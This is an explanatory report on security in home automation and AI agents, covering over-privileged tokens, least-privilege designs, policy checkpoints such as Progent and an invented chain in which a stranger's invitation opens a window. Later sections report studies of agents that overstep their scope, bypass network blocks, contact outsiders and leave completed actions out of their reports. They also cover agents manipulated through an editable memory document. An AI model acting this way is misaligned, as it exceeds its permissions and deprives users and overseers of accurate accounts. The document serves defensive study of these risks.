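Reading the rules also revealed a privacy risk that the labels did not capture. One participant had a rule that turned off the hall light when someone locked the front door. The rule passes both tests, because the people who can lock the door or notice that it is locked can also control and see the light. But IFTTT keeps a record of every run, so the participant could work out when family members came and went.

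Cobb and colleagues call these people incidental users. They found that 162 rules, or 22% of the total, were especially likely to react to someone other than the person who installed them. One participant had rules that responded when particular phones, including a babysitter's or pet sitter's, joined or left the Wi-Fi. Another participant's motion alert may have recorded neighbours on a shared pavement.

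The information-flow analysis did not flag 53 of these rules. It treats the user as the person to protect, so it counts moving information about a relative into the user's private records as safe, because the information becomes more secret. It flagged other rules for an unrelated reason. For example, a rule that made a journal entry whenever a named person was present breaks the integrity condition because that person can cause entries in the user's journal, though the person might be more concerned that the journal exists. The researchers saw no sign that any participant meant to spy on anyone, but they note that such records could be especially harmful in an abusive relationship. They did not interview the people whom the rules monitored.

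### Labelling the invented household

The labels from the 2020 study can also describe the chain from the stranger's invitation to the open window. The invitation is untrusted because anyone can send an email. The calendar is trusted because it was originally the resident's alone. The heater, the room temperature and the window are all restricted physical, because the resident lives alone and shares no apps, so only people in the home can control them.

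```
invitation arrives    →  create calendar event
(untrusted)              (trusted)                  VIOLATION

"home" event starts   →  turn on heater
(trusted)                (restricted physical)      safe

room passes 28°C      →  open window
(restricted physical)    (restricted physical)      safe
```

Both stored rules meet the integrity condition, but the agent's step violates it. The calendar could fairly be labeled untrusted now that it holds other people's invitations, but that would only move the violation from the agent's step to Rule 1, which would then let an untrusted event control a heater. Because the order is transitive, no label for the calendar can make every step safe when the chain starts with a stranger and ends at a window.

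Cobb and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with Google Calendar, which displays the name of the account that created each event. They could ask who can add an event or who can add one that appears to come from the user, and the answers differ. In the invented household, the stranger's meeting appears under the resident's name.

They also classed adding a calendar event as logging, which they judged unlikely to do harm. That is reasonable when each rule is examined separately, as they did, but here adding the calendar event turns on a heater.

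Rule 1 breaks the secrecy condition, since a private calendar entry leads to something that anyone in the room can notice, though a warm heater reveals very little. The window is more useful to an attacker, because a stranger can send invitations with different place names and watch from the street to learn which one triggers it.

### Counting risky combinations in agents

People who assess AI agents now count combinations of abilities in much the same way. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns users about combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In the 2017 study's terms, a stranger's text can take control of an agent with all three (an integrity violation) and make it send out private data (a secrecy violation).

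This is good design advice, because removing any one of the three closes that route for theft. It is less useful as a statistic for comparing agents, because nearly all of them have the combination. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports an assessment of 100 production agents that found it in 98% of them.

Running tools to check what they do lowers the count, as reading applets in context did. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 12,230 tools from public MCP servers. Based on their descriptions, 5,666 (46%) could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out, but running the tools confirmed such an ability in only 1,062 (8.7%). Part of the drop is due to tools that could not be tested, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that were hard to get and others would not run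 reliably. The share of working tools with such an ability is therefore probably above 8.7%. This figure is not comparable with the 2020 study's, because it counts confirmed abilities rather than confirmed harms.

Zhao and colleagues then built ten chains, each with one tool for each of the three abilities, and planted instructions in content that the agent would read. They tested each chain ten times. The most vulnerable chain leaked data in eight attempts, while one that combined a web scraper, a work planner and a record collection never did. Simply counting the tools with each ability would give all ten chains the same score. The researchers attributed the difference in leaks to how naturally the tools fit together.

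Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, give a formula that separates what such counts run together. For a path π through several of an agent's skills, in a given context h,

r(π, h) = a(π, h) × q(π, h)

where a is the probability that the agent takes the path, q is the probability that harm follows if it does, and r is the resulting risk. Suppose an agent takes a path in one task out of ten, and the path does harm one time in five. The risk is then 2% per task. (The numbers are invented.) A count of combinations establishes only that a path is available. It gives no value for a or q, and both can change with the request.

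Capability and intent need separate counts too. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Seven in ten showed evidence of at least one powerful ability, such as running commands or reading files, but only about one in twenty looked suspicious or malicious. Calling the whole first group "risky" would make it harder to spot the skills that most need attention, although an attacker can still use a harmless skill that has broad abilities.

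A more informative count would record the details on which the two IFTTT studies differed: who can write to each source the agent reads, who can see each place it writes to, and what its actions can change. It should also include other people whose messages and movements the agent handles, since Willison's list covers only the user's private data.

The low figures from 2020 do not apply to agents, though. Cobb and colleagues could set aside 204 integrity violations because the rules involved only added to a log or notified the user, and a person who sees a strange line in a spreadsheet will probably ignore it. An agent may read the same spreadsheet, inbox or calendar to decide what to do next, so a rule that was harmless when only people read the log can be the first step of an attack.

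## How much more access than a task needs do these platforms grant, and can it be narrowed?

A stranger's text can make an agent do only what the agent's tokens permit, so the possible damage depends on how much access the agent holds. The principle of least privilege, an old rule of computer security, is to give each program only the access it needs for its job. A program that holds more is over-privileged, and the excess is a subtraction of one set from another:

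excess access = access granted − access needed

Researchers could work out how much access home automation needs because an app's code or a rule's wording shows it. This is harder for agents, because the access they need depends on the request and sometimes on what they read while carrying it out.

### A battery monitor that can open the door

Fernandes, Jung and Prakash compared the access SmartThings granted to apps with the access those apps needed in *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (2016). They obtained the source code of 499 of the 521 apps in the SmartThings store in July 2015.

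SmartThings divided access into 64 capabilities, each a bundle of commands that a device accepts and readings that it provides. The lock capability, for example, contained the commands "lock" and "unlock" and a reading of whether the door was locked. One app in the store that locked the door automatically needed only "lock" but also got "unlock". With that extra command, misuse of the app could let a burglar in, not just shut the family out.

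The researchers wrote a program that compared the commands and readings each app's code used with those included in the capabilities the app had requested. At least 276 apps, or 55%, had requested capabilities that included commands or readings their code didn't use.

A separate flaw gave apps capabilities that they had never requested. When a user installed a battery monitor, SmartThings displayed a list of battery-powered devices to choose from without showing which capability the app had requested. If the user chose the door lock, the app received all of the lock's capabilities, so it could open the door and set new entry codes. Developers could not avoid this, because the platform connected apps to whole devices. Fernandes and colleagues found that 213 apps (43%) would receive capabilities they did not use. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers assumed users would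 choose the devices with the fewest capabilities. An app can have both kinds of excess, so the two percentages should not be added.

To show that the excess access mattered, the researchers built a battery monitor app that stole door lock codes. Any app with some access to a device could read every message the device sent, and when a user set a new code, the lock's message included it in plain text. The app then sent the code to the attacker by SMS. The researchers also surveyed 22 SmartThings users. Over 70% said they would be interested in a battery monitor and would give it access to a door lock. Only three people (14%) recognised that it could steal the codes.

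Some apps use their excess access for helpful features, which makes that access harder to remove. The researchers found 68 apps that used capabilities they had not requested. Gentle Wake Up, which slowly brightens the lights in the morning, also changed their colour if the lights allowed it. Another app played music when a door opened, and also switched the speaker on. If its developer had properly requested the switch capability, users would have seen two identical screens asking them to choose a speaker. Strictly enforcing the platform's permissions would have broken these apps, and the longer the platform waited, the more such apps there would be.

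Later researchers tried to find excess access from outside the platform. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) describes one such system, SmartAuth, which checks an app's code against the description given to users. This can work because the app's code is fixed and somebody has described its purpose in advance.

### One token for all of a user's rules

IFTTT had the same problem with online accounts. Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled-IFTTT*, distinguished two kinds of excess access. First, a rule uses one trigger and one action, but the average service on IFTTT offered 3.5 triggers and 2 actions, and a single token covered all of them. Second, the token might also permit operations that no IFTTT rule could use, and the researchers set out to measure this second kind.

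Of the 128 services whose approval process the researchers recorded, 107 left the scope blank or used an uninformative one, such as the single word "ifttt". The researchers could not intercept IFTTT's own tokens, which passed directly between servers, so they obtained equivalent ones, for instance by registering their own application and requesting the same scope.

They then called each of a service's functions twice, once with the working token and once with a deliberately corrupted copy. Writing sensible inputs for hundreds of functions would have taken too long, so they sent random ones, and many calls failed for that reason alone. They could still tell that the working token had access to a function if it produced an input error while the corrupted token was refused. Finally, they matched the accessible functions to IFTTT's triggers and actions by hand, counting a function as needed if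 it could plausibly serve one of them.

Tests of 941 functions in 24 services showed that in 18 services, IFTTT's token gave access to functions it did not need, an average of 26 per service. Triggers and actions used only about a third of the accessible functions. For example, IFTTT could delete files on Google Drive, although it offered no rule that deletes files. It could also replace the software on chips made by Particle, a company that sells parts for home-built electronics.

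According to the paper's summary, 75% of IFTTT's services were over-privileged, a figure based on 18 of the 24 services measured. Those 24 were not a random sample of the 297 in the catalogue. The researchers chose eight popular services and added all 16 services for physical devices that their method could measure. The result is strong evidence that over-privilege was common among important services, but 75% is a poor estimate for the whole catalogue.

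At 122 of the 128 services, users had to accept everything IFTTT asked for or not connect the account. Only four, including SmartThings and Facebook, let them choose which data or devices to share. Because IFTTT held the tokens of all its users, one break-in could have exposed millions of accounts.

### A token that fits one rule

Fernandes and colleagues designed a replacement in which a break-in would do much less harm. It splits the platform into a phone app that the user trusts and a cloud service that runs the rules but that the user does not have to trust. Their example is a rule that sends an email whenever someone adds an item to a shopping list.

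1. The user links the shopping list and the email account in the phone app. Each service gives the app a broad token, whose only use is to obtain narrower ones. The broad token never goes to the cloud service.
2. When the user creates the rule, the app exchanges the broad tokens for two narrow ones. Each permits a single function with fixed settings, such as the address to write to. The email service also records which trigger has to come first. The app sends the narrow tokens to the cloud service.
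3. When someone adds an item, the shopping-list service sends the cloud service a message with the time, an expiry time, the name of the trigger, the item itself and a digital signature.
4. The cloud service forwards this message to the email service together with the narrow token. The email service checks that the signature is genuine, that the message is new and has not expired, and that the trigger, function and settings match the rule. Only then does it send the email.

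Someone who took over the cloud service could not use these tokens to delete files or write to a different address. Reusing an old trigger message would fail the time check, and changing the item would invalidate the signature. The user sees no extra login screens, because the app obtains the narrow tokens by itself. In a prototype with two services modelled on real ones, the checks added less than 15 milliseconds to each run and reduced the number of rules the system could run by 2.5%. Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed, because every participating service has to make the change, even though it takes a developer only one extra line of code per function.

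An attacker inside the cloud service could still read everything that passes through it. Chen and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with minTAP, a system that works out which data each rule uses and releases only that data to the platform. If a rule texts the user the subject line of each new email, the platform would receive the subject line but not the sender's address.

Both designs work because a stored rule specifies everything it needs, but neither checks who caused the trigger. In the invented household, the stranger's "home" event does start on Thursday at two, so the calendar would sign a genuine trigger message and the heater would accept it. Rule-specific tokens would stop a hacked platform from running the heater at arbitrary times, but they would not stop the stranger from turning it on through the calendar.

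### What home platforms give an agent

Agents can now get this kind of broad access to a home in one step. By default, Home Assistant's MCP server offers a connected AI app every set of tools, including any that other add-ons provide later. One of the two built-in sets controls the devices the user has made available to voice assistants. The other manages Home Assistant itself and can read all logs and history and perform any action in the system.

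The server also requires an administrator account by default. This prevents a housemate with an ordinary account from connecting an agent to the full set of tools, but it gives any agent that connects administrator access. A read-only option, off by default, removes the tools that can make changes.

Home Assistant users have more ways to narrow access than IFTTT's users had. They can select individual sets of tools, or use a separate web address that offers only device control and doesn't require an administrator account. In the invented household, the resident could use that address and make only a reading lamp available. The defaults matter most for people who never open the settings, and Home Assistant's documentation does not report how many people that is.

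Constantin reports that Google Home, by contrast, lets an agent connected through its MCP server reach every device in the home and the history of what each has done, but does not let it unlock doors. Early testers used the history to count loads of laundry, and a parent can ask what the children did when they got home and receive the video clips. The children are incidental users in Cobb and colleagues' sense, because someone else connected the agent that reports on them. Google warns in its setup guide that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

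Google's general rules for linked apps are more fine-grained than this. According to Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app*, the manager of a home can grant or withdraw an app's access to selected types of device. For example, the manager could let a holiday rental app open locks but deny that access to a film-streaming app, which has no good reason to use them. A device type can still be too broad, though. The heater in the invented household is on a smart plug, so a permission for plugs would presumably cover both the heater and any lamps on the same kind of plug.

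These settings show what an agent may receive, but they do not give a percentage comparable to the 55% for SmartThings. Neither do the counts of MCP tools and agent skills in the previous section, because they record what a tool can do but not how much of that a task requires. An email tool that can send to any address gives an agent more access than it needs to summarise the inbox, but the same agent may need that access to write to a new customer.

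### Writing a policy for each request

One way to narrow access is to set permissions again for every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. A policy lists the tool calls the agent may make and limits their inputs. For instance, it might allow Slack messages to only one person. The checkpoint blocks any call the policy doesn't allow. Because it is an ordinary program rather than a language model, a persuasive email cannot make it allow a forbidden call.

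Writing a policy by hand for every request would often take longer than doing the task itself, so a language model writes it. For the first policy, the model is given only the user's request and the list of tools, so an attacker who can plant text in emails or web pages cannot influence it.

Narrowing access becomes difficult when the user's request doesn't contain the whole task. In one research example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list includes summarizing the user's recent mail and posting the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the agent now needs permission to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post a message. But one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The real task and the attack both require new permissions,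 and the instructions for both arrive in the text of an email.

Progent does not try to tell them apart by their wording. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, and let P′ be the new policy that the language model proposes. The new policy takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, decides whether this holds. Limiting Slack messages to the user's own name passes, because it only removes possibilities. Adding permission to send email fails and needs approval from the user or from a setting the user has chosen. A proposal that removes ten permissions and adds one also needs approval, because of the one it adds. Between approvals, the agent's access can therefore only shrink.

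Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks with planted instructions, mostly with agents based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as they did without Progent. With Claude Sonnet 4, which was already better at resisting planted instructions, the share on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

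In the main tests, Progent approved every widening automatically to imitate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee had no effect on the 1.0% attack success rate. The first policy, which the model generated before it received any outside text, accounted for about 96% of the total reduction. Without any later updates, it lowered the attack success rate in AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%.

The solver matters more when widenings are refused. Automatically refusing every widening let fewer attacks succeed than approving them all. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to just any recipient, and real users may not be that careful.

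The tests also put few limits on what the agent could read. In AgentDojo, the researchers let every task use common read-only tools that they considered non-sensitive. These tools help the agent find what it needs, but they also let planted text reach it. The researchers excluded two attacks that only steered the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, since the agent needs permission to choose a hotel anyway.

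A simpler defence in the same comparison removed whole tools that a task did not seem to need. It let more attacks through than Progent did and reduced the agent's usefulness more, because if a task needs to send one email, a filter on whole tools has to allow all email or none. SmartThings' lock capability was too broad for the same reason.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write Progent policies by hand, and that an update based on hostile text may loosen the limits. The solver partly addresses the second problem by detecting any loosening, but a user can still approve it. Shi and colleagues also planted instructions for the policy-writing model to allow more tools. Even with automatic approval, this raised the attack success rate only slightly.

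A fixed policy stays the same for every task, so it needs no updates. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a fixed set of 17 rules on an agent that runs commands on a computer. The complete system reduced successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. It relied partly on a sandbox, which limits what a program can touch on the computer, and 30.8% of attacks succeeded without it. Jing also tried only telling three language models to require approval before anything dangerous, and they still permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations, so a permission that exists only as an instruction to the model is weak.

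### How much does the request reveal?

Progent's first policy performed well, which suggests that an agent's needs are often more predictable than they seem. Summarizing unread mail, for example, requires reading mail but not sending it. Many requests in AgentDojo have similarly clear goals, and only 6% of the policy updates there widened the agent's access.

That 6% is a share of updates, and one task can have several. If a task had five updates, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, the chance of at least one approval request would be 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. A user who gave the agent twenty such tasks a day would then see approval requests in about five of them. The figure of five updates is illustrative, and widenings may well cluster in a few complicated tasks, which would make the true share of tasks with a request lower.

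Access is probably harder to narrow when the request is vague. "Sort out my week" could require almost any tool connected to a calendar or an inbox, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request may lead to a policy that is too broad. When an agent such as OpenClaw acts without a prompt, the policy-writing model may have no specific request to work from.

The agent in the invented household has the opposite problem. Its standing task is perfectly clear, and a good policy for it is short:

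```
allow  read mail
allow  create calendar event   (any title, time and place)
```

The agent has only the two permissions it needs. The stranger's invitation still gets through, because the policy is meant to let the agent copy invitations, and the window still opens. Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the access a task needs.

A stricter policy could forbid events with "home" as the place, since Progent's rules can refer to the inputs of a call. But the model that writes the policy is given only the request and the agent's tools, not Rule 1, which is stored on a different platform. Without that rule, "home" looks no more dangerous than "office". A resident who remembered the rule could add the restriction by hand as a permanent policy for every task, but the agent would then fail to copy a genuine invitation to meet at the resident's home. The policy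 cannot distinguish the two invitations because it checks the contents of the call but not who supplied them, which information-flow labels are designed to track.

### Why barring locks does not protect the window

Suppose the resident now also connects the agent to the home platform, and the platform bars it from unlocking doors, as Google Home does. The ban is sensible because it separates a dangerous command from safer ones, which SmartThings' lock capability failed to do, and removes the quickest way for planted text to open the front door. But it covers only unlocking, so it doesn't stop the agent from using the window opener.

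Adding windows to the ban would help less than one might expect, because barring an action prevents it only if no path in the earlier graph of rules leads to it from an action the agent may still take. The table shows the results of this test for the household.

| What the agent may do | How the window can still open |
|---|---|
| Anything in the home except unlock doors | The agent opens it directly |
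| Anything in the home except unlock doors or open windows | The agent turns on the heater, and Rule 2 opens the window |
| Read mail and write to the resident's calendar, with no access to devices | The agent creates a "home" event, Rule 1 turns on the heater, and Rule 2 opens the window |
| Read mail and write to a separate calendar that no rule uses | No route through these two rules |

In the second and third rows, Rule 2, not the agent, sends the command to the window. The rule uses its own valid access, which the resident granted when setting it up, so narrowing the agent's token does not narrow the rule's access.

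Fernandes and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness on SmartThings in 2016. Their app had no permission to use the alarm, but it sent a false message that appeared to come from a detector. Another app, which did have permission, responded by sounding the alarm. Smaller capabilities would not have prevented this, because the attacking app had none.

An agent that is barred from unlocking doors may still be able to unlock one indirectly. In Ozmen and colleagues' house, the robot vacuum's movement could cause an app to unlock a door, so an agent allowed to start the vacuum could get the door unlocked unless the platform also stopped that app. Barring the agent from unlocking doors would still have some value, because the indirect route works only in homes with such a setup.

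The last row of the table is the easiest fix for the household, and it is an ordinary narrowing of permissions. The agent copies invitations into a separate calendar, and Rule 1 continues to monitor only the calendar the resident types in. This requires a calendar service that can limit a token to a single calendar. The resident also has to check two calendars, and the room no longer warms up for a real meeting at home that arrives by invitation. No one could find this fix from the agent's task alone, because it requires knowing that Rule 1 exists and tracing its effects all the way to the window.

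## What changes when a language model chooses the next step?

The earlier diagram of the hypothetical household shows the agent's step from mail to calendar as if it were a stored rule. That works for a narrow task like copying invitations, but not for an agent that can use twenty tools in any order.

### Pairs of rules and sequences of calls

Twenty rules make 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs in which the first rule might set off the second. A program can check every pair, and the pairs also settle the longer chains. If rule A can trigger B and B can trigger C, the chain from A to C is already in the graph, subject to the conditions along it. Twenty tools allow

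20 + 20² + 20³ = 8,420

sequences of up to three calls, if the agent may use the same tool more than once. A fourth call would add another 160,000.

The two totals are not quite comparable, because 380 counts only pairs, and twenty tools have only 400 of those. The bigger difference is that pairs of tools reveal very little about longer sequences. Whether an agent sends an email after reading a web page may depend on what it found in the calendar earlier, so each longer sequence is a new case. Most of the 8,420 sequences are pointless and will never happen, but a list of links can't be used to identify them in advance. The total also ignores inputs, so an email tool counts once whether the agent uses it to write to the resident or to a stranger.

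Triggers are harder to list too. A rule runs when an event its platform defined beforehand occurs, such as the arrival of an email from a particular address. Any text an agent reads can lead to a call, including a file name or an error message, even if it contains no request. Xie and colleagues measured a mild form of this in SCR-Bench, a set of tests built around their path-risk formula. They gave ten models 118 decisions about risky requests in areas such as privacy, finance and human resources. The models approved an average of 15.7% of the requests when given unrelated background text, and 27.0% when given an ordinary description of a related task that authorised nothing. The effect varied widely between models. Kimi-K2's approval rate rose from 47.3% to 81.9%, while GPT-5.4's fell slightly.

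An agent also connects services that have nothing in common. Two rules can interact only through a shared service or something physical, so a program can look for interactions there. An agent chooses each call based on its whole context, the running text that holds the request and all earlier results, so anything it reads in one account can affect what it does in another.

With memory, text that an agent reads can affect its actions days or weeks later. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as keeping long-term notes and daily logs in ordinary files, which the agent can search later. The agent can also edit these files, including the ones that hold its operating instructions. A sentence in an email it reads on Monday can therefore influence a message it sends on Friday, after the email has dropped out of its context.

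### One request, several chains

Given the same trigger and conditions, a rule does the same thing every time. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested whether agents do too by giving six models the same 19 tasks ten times each. The tasks used simulated tools for mail, calendars, contacts and similar services. The tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. Over ten runs of each task, each model averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences of tools. The models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4, which are old by now, and newer ones may be more consistent.

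Across runs, the agents' tool sequences varied less than the inputs they gave the tools. On a scale where 1 means that all runs were identical, the sequences scored 0.87 and the inputs 0.69. Differences in sequence also lower the input score, because inputs to different tools at the same step usually count as completely different. Vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, lowered the scores to 0.79 for sequences and 0.52 for inputs.

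Yagubyan found that variation in the inputs did not predict whether an agent completed its task, and calls the variation benign. That is reasonable when a person reads the result, since a guest will understand an invitation whether "home" is in the title or the location field. But a stored rule may react to "home" in only one of those fields. In the invented household, the same invitation could turn on the heater in one run and not in the next, and a test of the agent would count both runs as successes.

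Testing is also less reassuring when an agent's route varies between runs. If an agent takes a harmful route in one run out of twenty, ten test runs will all avoid it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). On live accounts, each run can also change what the next one finds. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) notes that one of the assumptions behind its statistics fails if earlier runs modify a shared database.

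### Setting off a rule the agent cannot see

In the invented household, the agent's new calendar event triggers Rule 1, but the agent receives only a message confirming that the event exists. The agent may have finished its work by the time the heater comes on. Neither log contains the whole chain, since the agent's log shows one successful step and the home platform's log starts with an ordinary calendar event.

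Marghalani and colleagues describe an apartment entrance where three separately written rules share a motion sensor and together leave the apartment unsecured. Someone who reads all three rules can find the fault. If an agent had carried out one of the three actions on request, there would be only two rules to read, and neither would show the agent's action.

Showing the agent the rules would help, but this conflicts with narrowing its access. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, connected agents to Home Assistant through its general programming interface, which can manage automations as well as devices, and deliberately gave them access like that of a privileged user. They decided against the built-in interface for language models, which covers only the devices a user has exposed and excludes administrative tasks. A resident who limits an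 agent to one heater probably also prevents it from seeing the rules that the heater sets off. Letting the agent read the rules but not change them would ease the conflict, although the rules may reveal when the home is usually empty.

Agents can also write new rules, but they are worse at this than at operating devices. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. The best score was 95.3% for simple device control and 70.7% for setting up automations, such as lights that come on when a sensor detects motion. A resident will usually notice right away if the wrong lamp comes on, but a faulty rule may do nothing until its trigger occurs weeks later. By then, the agent may no longer have the original conversation in its context.

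No one knows how often agents set off unseen rules in real homes. A documented case outside the home had a similar structure and began with a missing web page.

### From a missing page to campus security

While setting up an experiment for *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues asked an agent, Magentic-One running GPT-5.2, to open a text file on a researcher's website. The file did not exist, and the agent received a simulated "404" error, the standard code for a missing page. The agent wrote a program to guess other addresses on the site, then tried an internet archive and several searches, which got it temporarily blocked. It found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file in the repositories there.

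One of those files contained a well-known AI safety test, which includes requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. Reading it led OpenAI to block the account behind the agent and report the matter to the account's billing contact. The matter eventually reached the university administration and campus security. The agent could not see the provider's check for dangerous content, just as the agent in the invented household cannot see Rule 1.

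A stored rule that tries to fetch a missing page normally fails. An agent receives the error as text and can choose another call, which is often why it is useful. Jha and colleagues use the term "accidental meltdown" for unsafe or harmful behaviour that follows an ordinary error without an attacker's involvement.

The researchers gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file, running a script or analysing data at a web address. They then made something go wrong. A file or a piece of software was missing, the agent lacked permission, or a website returned an error or an incomplete page. They did 2,000 of these runs, using five agent programs and nine models. Another language model labelled what the agents did. Experts checked 260 of the labelled behaviours and agreed with the model on the type of behaviour 96.5% of the time.

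In 1,297 of the runs (65%), the agent showed at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The behaviours fell into five classes:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope overreach | Searching unrelated folders or guessing hidden addresses on a website |
| Misleading reporting | Reporting findings from data that the agent never obtained |
| Unauthorised outreach | Emailing a stranger to ask for a file |
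| Boundary subversion | Turning off a security check or getting round a limit on requests |
| Unauthorised access and disclosure | Opening a protected file and revealing its contents |

The errors do seem to be responsible, because the same method found only one behaviour of this severity in 406 successful runs without an error. The 65% is less informative as a general rate because it depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Meltdowns occurred in 92% of runs when a website refused the agent for making too many requests, but in only 11% when a piece of software was missing. The severity scale is also broad, since an email that the agent prepared but never sent counts as medium. When a second model labelled a sample of the meltdown runs, it agreed with the meltdown label only 82% of the time.

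Agents left about half of their medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final reports to the user. Some of these were failed attempts or plans that the agents never carried out, but the agents also left out 41% of the actions they had completed. A user who reads only the final report may therefore never learn that a chain ran.

More reasoning effort did not prevent meltdowns in GPT-5. Jha and colleagues found them at all four levels they tested, from minimal to high. Some behaviours, including bypassing access limits and obtaining administrator rights, generally became more common as effort increased. Newer and larger OpenAI models also showed more of some behaviours, mostly those that require technical skill. The evidence for this difference between models is weaker because each of the other models had far fewer runs than GPT-5.

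An error can lead an agent to connect services that no rule had linked. In one run, a user asked the agent to analyse a file on a website, but the site kept blocking the agent for making too many requests. The agent tried an archive, then reached other parts of the site through an outside service and opened the site owner's CV. It took an email address from the CV, wrote to the owner to ask for the data, and then searched the owner's GitHub account. The email tool was simulated, so the owner received nothing. In 912 runs with GPT-5, the researchers counted 192 cases in which an agent contacted an outsider or took serious steps towards doing so.

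In another run, Claude Code found a way around a network block and saved instructions for it in its memory files. Its final report mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions. The researchers did not test whether a later session would use them.

Runs with meltdowns were longer on average, so one remedy is to limit the number of steps an agent can take. A limit of five steps would have prevented half of the meltdowns outside the Claude Code trials, but it would also have cut short 35% of the successful runs in which nothing went wrong.

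### Six agents and twenty testers

The agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues had more services to use and more people to deal with. Six OpenClaw agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, each had a virtual computer, file storage, access to the chat service Discord and an email account to manage. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The paper describes eleven cases, most of which the testers provoked. It aims to show that certain failures can happen, not to measure how often they do.

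In one case, a tester told an agent named Ash a secret and then asked it to delete the email that mentioned the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email. The tester kept pressing, and with the tester's approval, Ash reset its entire local mail setup, which cut off its own access to the mailbox. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the mail provider's server. The next day, Ash's owner asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, revealing that there had been a secret.

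The tester caused the first half of that chain, but the second half needed only an ordinary request from the owner and an agent with memory of the previous day. By the IFTTT studies' definition, the chain is a secrecy violation, although no rule connected the mailbox to Moltbook. Ash also posted on Discord and Moltbook a report about its first week of email. The report named six researchers who had not agreed to this, and one of them complained.

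In another case, which unlike those above was an attack, an agent's memory linked services over a longer period. A tester persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. The document was on a GitHub page that the tester could edit, and the tester later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in certain ways, and a list of banned members. Ash then tried to get another agent to shut down by emailing it, and removed people from the server. To predict this, a program like iRuler would have needed to know what was in Ash's memory and what the tester would later add to the page.

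The testers also created a loop by telling Ash and an agent called Flux to answer each other's messages and end each answer with a question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is about as much text as a short novel, so the cost was small. The earlier loop between missed calls and calendar appointments simply repeated itself, but in this one the agents took new steps that nobody had asked for. They began to design a system for coordinating their work, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

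The agents in this study rarely took the initiative, and their scheduled tasks often failed to run. People who installed OpenClaw for themselves had problems even when no one was testing it. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, had been using OpenClaw to email himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and wrote to random contacts. Later that month, according to Krebs on Security, the agent kept deleting Summer Yue's email while she sent it instant messages ordering it to stop. Both accounts come from the users themselves, and neither establishes the technical cause.

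### Harmless parts and harmful combinations

Ash could make a private matter public only because it had access to both a mailbox and Moltbook, although each is fairly harmless alone. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind iRuler, measured how common such combinations are among agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts. Their program, SkillReact, searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network, then looks for ten dangerous combinations. A skill that can both read files and send data fails the check even without another skill.

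Of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public library of skills for OpenClaw, 651 passed when checked individually. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 22% had a dangerous combination of abilities. As with IFTTT rules, most of the warnings turned out not to be real risks on closer reading. A human reviewer, assisted by two language models, checked 200 of the flagged combinations. Weighted by how common each type was, about 18% were real risks, with a margin of error from 11% to 27%.

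Wang, Qian and colleagues estimate from this that about 4% of all pairs are risky, assuming that a pair's warnings tend to be right or wrong together. At that rate, someone who installed 20 of the 651 skills at random would have 190 pairs and could expect about eight risky ones.

A risky pair of skills does not necessarily lead to harm. In a further test, the researchers directly asked six models to download and run an unknown program. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a pair of skills installed that together made this possible, in 12 with an unrelated pair, and in 17 with no skills, so the risky pair did not make them more willing. The test has limited bearing on accidents because the request was openly risky and the models only had to answer in text. It could not show whether an agent doing an innocent task would combine two skills by itself.

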